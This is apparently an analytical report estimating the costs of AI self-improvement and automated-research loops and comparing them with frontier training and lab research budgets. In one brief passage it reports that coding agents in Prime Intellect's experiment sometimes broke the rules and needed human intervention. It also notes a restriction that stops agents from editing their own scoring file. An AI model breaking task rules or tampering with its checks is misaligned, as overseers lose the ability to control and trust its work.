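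None of these systems uses its findings to rewrite its own code or retrain its base model, so none is a self-improving agent in the full sense. AI-Supervisor comes closest, because its memory is part of the scaffold and lasts from one project to the next. Long tested this on three related projects in AI safety. The database grew from 7 entries to 19 and linked the projects in 16 places. But the system found 15 research gaps in total, the same number as the versions without a lasting memory, so the test doesn't show that the memory made later projects more productive.

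The template-based AI Scientist has a weaker kind of feedback. Lu and colleagues suggest that it could run indefinitely, with each generation of ideas building on the last. This would add to its list of ideas without changing the program that turns them into papers. So far, the clearest improvement has come from outside the system. Yamada and colleagues found that newer base models write higher-scoring papers.

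Someone could make the AI Scientist self-improving by letting it edit its own pipeline and keeping the edits that lead to better papers. If each new version had to write 30 papers at $25 each, testing one version would cost $750. Testing 80 versions, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine made, would cost $60,000, not including the cost of having people read the papers. Evaluating versions on a coding benchmark is much cheaper, because automated tests can check whether a program works without a person reviewing the result.

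## What does it cost when the loop trains a model?

A loop that trains a model can cost $24 for a night on one rented GPU, or about $60,000 for a search through nearly 1,800 model designs. Most of the money usually goes to GPU time rather than API calls. These loops use small models to keep costs down, but checking a finding on a larger model can cost more than the search that produced it.

### Why every test needs a training run

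When an agent edits its scaffold, it can test the new version as soon as it saves the file. A changed model doesn't exist until someone trains it. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new data, can take less than a minute. Changing the architecture (the layout of the computations inside the model) usually means training from scratch, because the old weights no longer fit. The cost is therefore:

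run cost = models trained × GPU-hours per model × price per GPU-hour + API cost

Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where the parameters are the model's weights. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program calculates how to adjust that weight.

Willison (2026) quotes a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who reports training a model that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. That is about $3 per GPU-hour (73 / (8 × 3.04)), more than the $2.50 assumed earlier for the Mendel Gödel Machine.

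### Four loops

Four experiments are documented in enough detail to estimate their cost. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, in which a model learns to write its own fine-tuning data. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that invents and trains new architectures. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports on 16 agents that searched for the same kind of architecture with fewer but larger tests. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes two coding agents that tune the optimizer, the rule that updates a model's weights during training.

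| Loop | Parameters | Models trained | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 7 billion | 1,500 short fine-tuning runs | 24 (H100) | $72 | 39.7% to 47.0% on questions about new passages |
| ASI-Arch | 20 million, then 340 million and 1.3 billion | 1,773, then about 150 and 5 | about 20,000 | $60,000 | 0.97 points over the starting design, averaged over 14 benchmarks |
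| Liu and colleagues | 150 million | 63 | 680 (a low estimate) | $2,000 | 3.1% lower perplexity (error in predicting text) |
| Prime Intellect | 124 million | about 10,000 | about 14,000 (H200) | $42,000 | 2,990 to 2,930 training steps to reach a set loss |

The dollar column treats every GPU as an H100. An H200 usually rents for somewhat more, and an older chip for less.

### Loops that fine-tune a model

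SEAL's model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on that list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the system tests each list three times to reduce noise. It keeps the best list for each passage and trains the model to write more like those. Zweiger and colleagues ran two such rounds, each taking about six hours on two H100s:

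50 passages × 5 lists × 3 repeats = 750 fine-tuning runs per round

6 hours × 2 GPUs × 2 rounds × $3 = $72

A test therefore costs about 5 cents. The cost is low because the system adjusts only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and because each list is short. The $72 excludes the final evaluation and the search for good training settings, which had 200 possible combinations.

The paper reports a gain from 33.5%, with training on the passage alone, to 47.0%. Adding lists that the model wrote before the loop had trained it gave 39.7%, so the loop added 7.3 points. Lists from GPT-4.1, a larger model, gave 46.3%, and buying those would cost very little. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's lists was clearer, at 43.8% to 39.4%, when Zweiger and colleagues trained one model on 200 passages together. Running the loop for longer may not help much, since they saw diminishing returns after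 two rounds. When they applied one edit after another to the same model, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined.

Self-play costs more. In this method a model sets problems, tries to solve them, and learns from an automatic check of the answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models this way for 500 steps, without any problems written by people. Later papers give GPU-hours for similar runs:

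- *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) used four H100s for 73 hours, or 292 GPU-hours, to train an 8-billion-parameter model over 15 iterations. Training the model to solve problems took 43 of the 73 hours.
- *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) reports about 552 GPU-hours for training a search agent, excluding periodic validation.
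- *StudyBench* (2026) measured 614 GPU-hours for R-Zero, another self-play method, on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its A800 GPUs are older and usually cheaper than H100s.
- *GameSmith* (2026) reports about 9,100 GPU-hours for twelve runs, or roughly 760 each.

At $3 per GPU-hour, each run costs about $900 to $2,300. The whole *GameSmith* study took about 14,000 GPU-hours, or $42,000, 18 times the cost of one of its main runs.

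Longer runs may be a poor use of money. *StudyBench* tracked five self-improvement methods on the same model as GPU time increased, and all five methods' scores eventually plateaued or declined. ACE stopped improving after 8.5 of its 62.5 GPU-hours. GEPA, which rewrites prompts without changing the model's weights, reached the highest plateau, at 44.3%. These results cover only one model and one set of textbook-based problems, but they are a good reason to save intermediate versions and stop when the score stops rising.

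### Loops that search for an architecture

ASI-Arch and the team of 16 agents both worked on linear attention. In a standard language model, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a fixed-size memory, and researchers are still looking for the best way to update the memory.

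ASI-Arch started from a human design called DeltaNet. In each cycle, a language model read about past experiments, proposed a change and wrote the code. Other model calls filtered out near-copies and faulty code before training began. The system then trained the design at 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. It ran 1,773 of these small tests, using about 10,000 GPU-hours in total, or 5.6 GPU-hours and $17 per test.

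By the rule for training compute, a test should need about 6 × 20 million × 1 billion = 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP. A chip capable of 10^15 operations per second would finish that in five minutes at 40% of full speed, but the actual time was almost 70 times as long. Slower chips could explain part of the gap, as could time spent on benchmarks and crashed runs. Very small models also tend to leave most of a large GPU idle. A FLOP count can therefore badly understate the cost of small experiments.

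Long tests are normal in this kind of search. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a later system that designs architectures, training data and training algorithms, also reports that testing each architecture takes hours of GPU training.

Liu and colleagues ran far fewer tests and spent more compute on each. Their 16 agents all used GPT-6 Astra, but each had a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or cache design. The agents had 80 turns to propose a design. Two reviewing agents checked each proposal before any training, and 63 designs reached a full test, which took 1.56 × 10^19 FLOP per design. If the same chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, each test takes about 11 GPU-hours and costs $32. The real cost is probably higher, because new architectures rarely run that efficiently.

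With tests at this price, API calls could again be a large share of the total cost. If each of the 80 turns used $25 of tokens for reading, proposing, reviewing and coding, the API calls would cost as much as the GPUs.

### Loops that tune a training script

The cheapest way to start is autoresearch, which Karpathy (2026) released in March. An agent edits a small training script, trains for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. The time limit fixes the price of each test at about 25 cents on an H100. Eight hours overnight allows up to 96 tests and costs $24, plus the agent's API calls. Under the instructions reprinted in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may not edit the file that holds the time limit and the scoring code.

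Other groups have tested agents on the same setup. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports seven accepted improvements from a team of agents using one H100. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) adapted the task to an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

Prime Intellect's experiment was much larger. Over two weeks, Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 runs on a public challenge to train a fixed model on fixed data in the fewest steps. Each run used about 1.4 GPU-hours, or $4.20, for a total of about $42,000. The company's extra cost was probably well below that, because it used machines that were otherwise idle. The agents also used 23.9 billion tokens, including cached ones, which adds about $12,000 at an assumed average of $0.50 per million.

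For this, the agents cut the record by 60 steps, or 2%. They relied heavily on ideas people had published for the same challenge, some while the experiment was running. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and the agents did not improve on the baseline. People also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or stopped working.

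### Do findings on small models carry over to large ones?

All of these searches use small models because the cost of training rises steeply with size. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to model size, so a model with ten times the parameters trains on ten times the tokens and takes about 100 times the compute. Testing an idea on a model a tenth of the size therefore takes around 1% of the compute, but this is only useful if ideas that help the small model also help the large one.

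ASI-Arch provides the most data on whether small tests can identify designs worth training at a larger size. Of the 1,773 small designs, 1,350 passed the first filter. Xu and colleagues trained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the existing designs at that size. That success rate of about 70% suggests that the small test is a useful filter, although nobody scaled up the rejected designs for comparison.

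Scores in the small test barely predicted scores at the larger size. Among the 105 successful designs, the four with the highest benchmark scores at 20 million parameters averaged 43.4 at 340 million, and the four with the lowest averaged 43.3. Chance explains some of this, because with 500 questions per benchmark it moves a small model's average by nearly a point, and the successful designs ranged only from about 36 to 41. Even so, a group that scaled up only its best few small models would have missed the design that scored highest at 340 million, which beat a strong baseline by only 0.4 points in the small test.

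Xu and colleagues then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. All five beat DeltaNet, by between 0.07 and 0.97 points. The best one beat it by 1.5 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 on six new ones. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, which also favours the new designs. They process 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same GPU time.

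Liu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving each design the same number of FLOP. They retrained their winner, Context-First DeltaNet, at 1.3 billion parameters and compared it with the design they had started from:

| Measure | Change at 150 million parameters | Change at 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 3.1% lower | 1.9% lower |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 4.4% lower | 1.6% lower |
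| Common-sense questions | −0.3 points | +1.9 points |
| Finding facts planted in a long text | +4.0 points | +0.4 points |

The new design still performed better, but three of the four gains shrank and the large gain in retrieval almost disappeared. The quick retrieval test used during the search had shown an even larger gain of 21 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less could be noise.

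The best example of a small-scale idea that worked on large models is Muon, an optimizer from the same family of public speed challenges. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), it first appeared in training runs for a 124-million-parameter model and later went into two frontier-scale models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. However, people invented Muon. An AI agent is credited in four of the 77 records that METR classified, none of them in its two deepest categories. METR also warns that the largest efficiency gains in AI have come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale. A small test would undervalue such ideas and let through tricks that help only small models.

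A tight time limit also biases results toward changes that fit in more training steps. Some of the seven improvements in *AutoScientists* work this way, within a limit of 300 seconds on one H100, and they may do little for a run that lasts weeks on other hardware.

The choice of score matters too. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search but scored models only on how well they predicted text, as autoresearch does, the winner did much better on LAMBADA but worse on common-sense questions and retrieval.

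### What a confirming run costs

A first check of an idea from autoresearch could be a full GPT-2-class run. That run costs $73 at Karpathy's price, about as much as 290 five-minute tests.

Checking an architecture at 1.3 billion parameters costs thousands of dollars. At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured, training each design on 15 billion tokens would take 1,000 to 1,200 hours. If those speeds are for one GPU, each design would cost $3,000 to $3,600, and five new designs plus three older ones for comparison would use about 7,900 GPU-hours. That fits within the roughly 10,000 GPU-hours left after the small tests.

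Liu and colleagues trained their winning model on 87 billion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 45 times as much as one of their small tests. If the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, that is about 490 GPU-hours and $1,500. At the much slower speeds in the ASI-Arch paper, it would be about 6,000 GPU-hours and $18,000. Evaluating the winning model also requires training other models of the same size for comparison. Liu and colleagues trained four models at this scale, which together took nearly three times as much compute as all 63 small tests.

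Another tenfold increase in model size, with ten times the text, would raise the cost of one confirming run to about $150,000, even at the faster speed. A fair comparison also needs at least one baseline model, so testing a single idea from a $2,000 search would cost about $300,000.

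## How do these sums compare with the budget of a frontier training run?

The compute for a frontier training run in 2026 costs roughly $100 million to $500 million, enough for thousands of runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine at $22,000 each. A leading laboratory's whole research budget would pay for hundreds of thousands, because the final training run is only a small part of the laboratory's spending. But one heavy user of coding agents at OpenAI also spends $22,000 in about three days.

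### What a frontier run costs now

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan adds that public estimates have typically been too high. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it learns from graded attempts.

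In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute, and he works with a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Kaplan says outside guesses of this kind tend to be too high, and Nesov halves an earlier estimate for another Claude model in the same comment.

Other companies may need more compute for a model of the same quality. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their data, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

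The estimates for other companies are higher. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices of about $2 per GPU-hour and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. The electricity, 310 gigawatt-hours, would cost only $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch AI assumes. Both methods use the same count of GPU-hours, which is based on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't confirm the count.

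Epoch AI's database does not yet show a billion-dollar training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in the database up to July 2026 and puts its cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023.

Epoch AI's older estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows how uncertain such figures can be. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. The actual cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, since all three inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges.

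### Converting dollars to FLOP

To compare a sum in dollars with a training run in FLOP, we need a price for computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (useful FLOP per second × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed, as assumed in earlier examples, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. The assumed rental price is $2.50 an hour.

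For a training run of 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 / (1.44 × 10^18) = 69.4 million GPU-hours

69.4 million × $2.50 = $174 million

For the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000:

$22,000 / $2.50 = 8,800 GPU-hours

8,800 × 1.44 × 10^18 = 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The training run's 69.4 million GPU-hours are about 7,900 times the experiment's 8,800. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists the largest known AI data centre as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At full capacity, it could do the training run's work in about two days and the experiment's in 21 seconds.

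The $174 million is probably low. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses only 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3. At 10^26 FLOP, the cost is $120 million with their most favourable values and $560 million with their least favourable, or about 5,500 to 25,500 times $22,000. The 15% to 35% range is for the H800, which has the same maximum speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections, so 40% of maximum speed is more plausible on an H100 than on an H800.

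A FLOP costs more in reinforcement learning because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them, and generating text uses the chip less efficiently than training does. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of maximum speed for this stage. If a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP ran at 10% and the rest at 40%, the total would rise from $174 million to $304 million. Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the cost because the chip can do about one and a half times as many operations per second. With it, the whole run at 40% would cost about $115 million.

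None of these prices includes staff. In an older study, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. If that still holds, a model that required $174 million of computing would cost about $245 million to $340 million in total. The $22,000 also excludes researchers' time, so it is fairer to compare only the computing costs.

### Why the $22,000 probably bought less computation

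Zhang and colleagues probably used much less computation than the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that $22,000 would buy if all of it went on renting GPUs and using them efficiently. They spent the money on API calls, and an API price also has to cover the provider's staff, idle machines and any profit. The GPUs that answer the calls also generate text less efficiently than they train models.

A rough estimate is possible from the token price. At $3 per million input tokens, $22,000 buys at most 7.3 billion fresh tokens. Reading a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but if it uses 100 billion weights per token, the run took

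2 × 100 billion × 7.3 billion = 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a ninth of the ceiling, and the 10^26 FLOP run would be almost 70,000 times as large. The model would have to use about 860 billion weights per token to reach the ceiling. The ceiling is rough because a provider with its own chips may pay less than $2.50 an hour, and one that sells below cost gives customers more computation than they pay for.

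The gap between paid time and useful work can be even larger for loops that rent GPUs. ASI-Arch's small tests took almost 70 times as long as their FLOP count implied. Dollars are therefore a better measure of what an experimenter can afford, while FLOP better measures how much computation took place.

### The research budget behind the final run

A final training run is the last step of a long search. Before it starts, the company tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate how much this adds for three companies:

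- OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models.
- MiniMax, a Chinese company, spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, with 22.6% going to final runs.
- Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, with 12.3% going to final runs.

OpenAI's $5 billion would pay for about 227,000 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. MiniMax's entire research budget would pay for about 6,400 such runs, but not for one training run of 10^26 FLOP at $174 million.

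These percentages are shares of spending. The final run's share of the actual computation is probably higher, because experiments leave GPUs idle more often, with failed jobs and waits between tests. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the uncertain training cost of one video model, Hailuo. Without the Hailuo models, it would fall to about 12%.

The cost of testing ideas explains why exploration takes so much of the budget. Testing one idea at a tenth of the size of a 10^26 FLOP model takes about 1% of the full run's compute and costs $1.74 million. The 16 agents that searched for a linear attention design tested 63 candidates for about $2,000. Testing that many at a tenth of the frontier model's size would cost $109 million, nearly two thirds of the cost of the final run.

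Total spending has since grown a lot. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. That includes running Claude for customers, so the research share is smaller. At this rate, the company spends $174 million in about 38 hours and $22,000, the cost of one Darwin Gödel Machine run, in 17 seconds. If a quarter of the money went to research, it would pay for about 450,000 such runs a year.

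The final run is thus a poor measure of what it takes to stay at the frontier, and it may become a worse one. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心 on the same article by Kaplan, describes his view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, as AI makes research more productive. Developers would still need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

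The published loops also have research costs beyond their headline runs. The main experiments in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper cost roughly $49,000, about 2.2 times its headline run, while OpenAI's research compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs. OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget is about 100,000 times the cost of the paper's main experiments. This is a fairer comparison than the ratio of 227,000, which compares a year of OpenAI's research with a single run.

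### What laboratories spend on their own agents

Laboratories also run coding agents for their own researchers. This spending is the closest match to the self-improvement experiments, because both buy tokens for agents that write and test code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. By the company's own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

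OpenAI's heaviest users go through more than $7,000 of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). At $7,000 a day, one of them would match the cost of a Darwin Gödel Machine run in just over three days and would use $1.75 million, or about 80 runs' worth, over 250 working days. A hundred such users would use $175 million a year, about the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

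The hundred people are hypothetical, and the heaviest users are not typical. The median OpenAI researcher rarely used coding agents at the start of 2026, though use has risen quickly since. Emberson values the researchers' use at API prices, the prices a customer would pay, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI's own cost is the hardware and electricity, which is probably lower.

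The token figure also leaves out the cost of the GPUs that run the agents' experiments. For an agent that tunes a training script, those GPUs can cost more than the tokens, as they did in Prime Intellect's experiment.

Even with these reservations, the $22,000 looks small next to spending at OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiment only once, but three more runs would cost about as much as the tokens one heavy user there uses in two working weeks.

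### Who paid for the base model?

The main objection to these ratios is that every cheap loop uses a base model that someone else paid to train. The Darwin Gödel Machine called Claude, and the Mendel Gödel Machine used a downloaded copy of Qwen. Autoresearch trains a small model from scratch, but the agent that edits the training script is a large model. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's base model had cost $174 million to train, the loop would account for about 0.013% of the total cost.

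Much of the ability also comes from the base model, as the Mendel Gödel Machine's high starting score showed. The self-improvement loop gets more out of an existing model, which can also do many other things, so $22,000 spent on the loop doesn't buy the same thing as a training run that costs 7,900 times as much.

The reply is that the training cost has already been paid. Once a company sells access to a model or releases its weights, the next user doesn't have to train it again. If N groups each run a loop that costs c on a model that cost F to train, the average cost per group is

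F/N + c

If groups split the fixed cost F of $174 million equally and each pays c, $22,000, for one run, a single group would pay about $174 million. The average would be $39,400 per group with ten thousand groups and $22,174 with a million. Each additional run would add $22,000 to the total in every case.

The price of a hosted model may already include some of F. Suppose customers spend $2 billion on a model that cost $174 million to train. A fair share of the training cost for someone who spends $22,000 is then 22,000 × 174 million / 2 billion, or about $1,900. Adding that to the API bill would count it twice, provided the company's prices cover its training costs. If the company is running at a loss, its investors provide part of the subsidy. With an open-weight model, the developer has paid the whole training cost, and the user pays only for hardware.

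A company behind the frontier can also skip many failed experiments by copying published ideas, training on text that a leading model wrote, or just learning that something is possible. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this, reasoning that such a company should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits the prediction, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Self-improvement loops benefit in the same way, as Prime Intellect's agents did from published ideas.

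The reply is right for a group that wants to run a scaffold-editing loop, which needs only the API budget or the GPUs. But it doesn't show that AI systems can cheaply produce better base models. If each round of improvement requires a new frontier model, someone has to pay F again every round, plus the cost of the experiments behind it. No loop described so far has done this. The largest model trained in the linear attention search took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 140,000 times less than 10^26.

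### The main experiments against these budgets

The table compares the costs given earlier with $174 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024, and $7,000 a day for a heavy user of agents. Those costs don't all cover the same things. The AI Scientist-v2 figure leaves out hardware, for instance, and the figures for several of the training loops leave out API calls. The training loops' GPU costs assume $3 per GPU-hour. At $2.50 they would be a sixth lower, which makes little difference at this scale.

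| Experiment | Cost | Number a 10^26 FLOP training run would pay for | Number OpenAI's 2024 research compute would pay for | Days of one heavy user's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent, 30 self-edits | $15 | 12 million | 330 million | 0.002 |
| Autoresearch, one night | $24 | 7.2 million | 210 million | 0.003 |
| AI Scientist-v2, one paper | $25 | 6.9 million | 200 million | 0.004 |
| SEAL, two rounds | $72 | 2.4 million | 69 million | 0.01 |
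| Meta Agent Search, one run | $300 | 580,000 | 17 million | 0.04 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench run | $1,920 | 90,000 | 2.6 million | 0.3 |
| Linear attention search by 16 agents | $2,000 | 87,000 | 2.5 million | 0.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine and two rival methods | $5,000 | 35,000 | 1 million | 0.7 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, one run | $7,000 | 25,000 | 710,000 | 1 |
| Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench run | $13,000 | 13,000 | 380,000 | 1.9 |
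| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench run | $22,000 | 7,900 | 230,000 | 3.1 |
| Prime Intellect's optimizer search, with tokens | $54,000 | 3,200 | 93,000 | 7.7 |
| ASI-Arch, whole search | $60,000 | 2,900 | 83,000 | 8.6 |

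## How are the costs likely to change?

Repeating an old experiment is getting much cheaper, but frontier research is not. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 run would cost roughly $100 with small models from 2026, but slightly more than the original price with a newer model from the same Claude tier. Experiments are also likely to need more tests, because the remaining gains are smaller and harder to detect.

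### The cost of one attempt

Staying in the same tier has brought no saving. The 60-task SWE-bench test that cost $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs $370 with Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with Haiku 4.5, as Weng and colleagues estimated. If the original run made the same number of tests, and the cost of edits changed in proportion, the totals would be:

$22,000 × 370/350 = about $23,300 with Sonnet 4.5

$22,000 × 120/350 = about $7,500 with Haiku 4.5

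The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much further. *SelfSearch* starts from an adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent. Its 120 SWE-bench test tasks include 60 that the Darwin Gödel Machine used in its own search.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original run) | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent's score | 20.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Cost per attempt | $5.83 | $0.0096 | $0.0214 |
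| Estimated cost of the whole run | $22,000 | $87 | $123 |

The last row uses the earlier reconstruction of the run, with 3,690 test attempts and 80 edits. The price of an edit comes from a comparison method in *SelfSearch* that used a stronger model to make ten edits and ran about 110 test attempts. That method cost $7.53 with the GPT models and $7.90 with the DeepSeek models. Subtracting the cost of the tests leaves about 65 cents per edit with GPT and 55 cents with DeepSeek, so 80 edits would cost $52 or $44. Editing was about 2% of the original bill, but it would be 60% of the new one with GPT and 36% with DeepSeek.

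These totals may be too low because better models write fewer broken agents, so more agents would go on to the longer tests. But even if all 80 agents attempted 200 tasks each, the tests would cost only about $150 with Luna and $340 with DeepSeek.

Caching explains much of the drop in cost. DeepSeek V4 Flash read about 1.5 million tokens per attempt, which would have cost over $4.50 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for fresh input. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million fresh tokens and $0.003 per million cached ones, and the reported cost implies that about 98% of the tokens were cached. Caching can save little more, so further price cuts will have to come from better models, cheaper hardware or lower profit margins.

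A $100 rerun would also leave less room for improvement, because the agent would start at 75% to 82%. Some of that score may come from answers in the model's training data. Researchers will probably move to harder benchmarks, where attempts cost more. Compared with SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent in *SelfSearch* cost 1.4 to 2.4 times as much per task on SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a set of command-line tasks).

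### How fast models get more efficient

Algorithmic efficiency rises when training a model to a given level of ability takes less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of its growth that include threefold a year for pretraining and tenfold a year for the whole training process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) gives an estimate of about sixfold a year.

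A sixfold yearly saving in training computation reduces the computation needed to run a model by a smaller factor. If developers shrink the model and its training text in equal proportion, each becomes √6, or about 2.4, times smaller, and running the model takes about 2.4 times less computation per token. Over the 21 months between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 2026 models in the table, that rate would reduce the cost about fivefold. The actual cost per attempt fell by a factor of 270 to 600, so caching, shorter attempts, cheaper hardware and pricing decisions probably account for most of the drop. Algorithmic efficiency alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting next year's API costs.

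Algorithmic progress is a better guide to future costs for loops that train models, although estimates disagree for small models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. But they also cite an estimate of 2.5 times a year at the frontier and only 1.5 times at small scale. If that estimate is right, the small models used in cheap training loops benefit least.

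### Why smaller gains need more tests

Early in a search, one good edit can add ten points to the score. Later edits may add only one or two, which are hard to distinguish from luck.

Suppose the old agent solves 50% of tasks and the new one solves 52%. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% risk of seeing one when there is none. If the two agents try separate samples of tasks, each needs

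n = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² = about 9,800 attempts

The 7.84 comes from the two chosen error rates, and the part in brackets measures the random variation in the agents' results. Detecting a ten-point gain takes about 380 attempts per agent, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 25 times as many.

Giving both agents the same tasks helps a lot, because only the tasks on which their results differ carry information. Suppose the new agent alone solves 6% of the tasks and the old agent alone solves 4%, so they differ on 10%. The number of tasks falls to

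n = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = about 2,000

Two agents would then make about 4,000 attempts. This comparison would cost about $23,000 at the original $5.83 per attempt, as much as the whole Darwin Gödel Machine run, and about $85 at DeepSeek's 2.1 cents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so under the same assumptions even the full benchmark can reliably detect only gains of about four points or more.

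An experimenter who picks the top scorer from many agents may also be picking one that was just lucky. Suppose 20 agents are equally good, and each solves 50% of tasks on average. If each tries 60 tasks, the top scorer will get about 62% by luck. The experimenter has to test it again on new tasks to find out that it is no better than the rest.

Very hard tasks make even the first screening unreliable. *Hyperagents* gives an agent the full test only if it solves at least one of ten screening tasks. An agent that can solve 20% of tasks passes this screen 89% of the time, but one that can solve 2% passes only 18% of the time. On a benchmark that hard, the screen would need more tasks to avoid rejecting most working agents.

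The trend probably won't reverse as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Learning more before each test

Some newer methods try to gather more information before running a test. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a program for a fixed task without changing the agent itself. The two tasks are packing items into bins as they arrive and choosing which job a machine should do next.

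The rival system, OpenEvolve, asks a model for a new program in a single request and then scores it. In AgenticEvolve, the agent can first run up to ten experiments on test cases it makes up. In one run, the agent found that 58% of the wasted space under the starting rule was in bins with gaps too small for any item, and it used this finding to write a better rule before submitting anything for scoring.

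| Task and model | AgenticEvolve's cost to match OpenEvolve's final quality | Full OpenEvolve run | Full AgenticEvolve run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | $0.15 | $3.06 | $1.08 |
| Bin packing, GLM | $0.96 | $0.69 | $4.48 |
| Bin packing, Qwen | $0.08 | $1.10 | $3.69 |
| Scheduling, DeepSeek | $0.19 | $1.84 | $0.60 |
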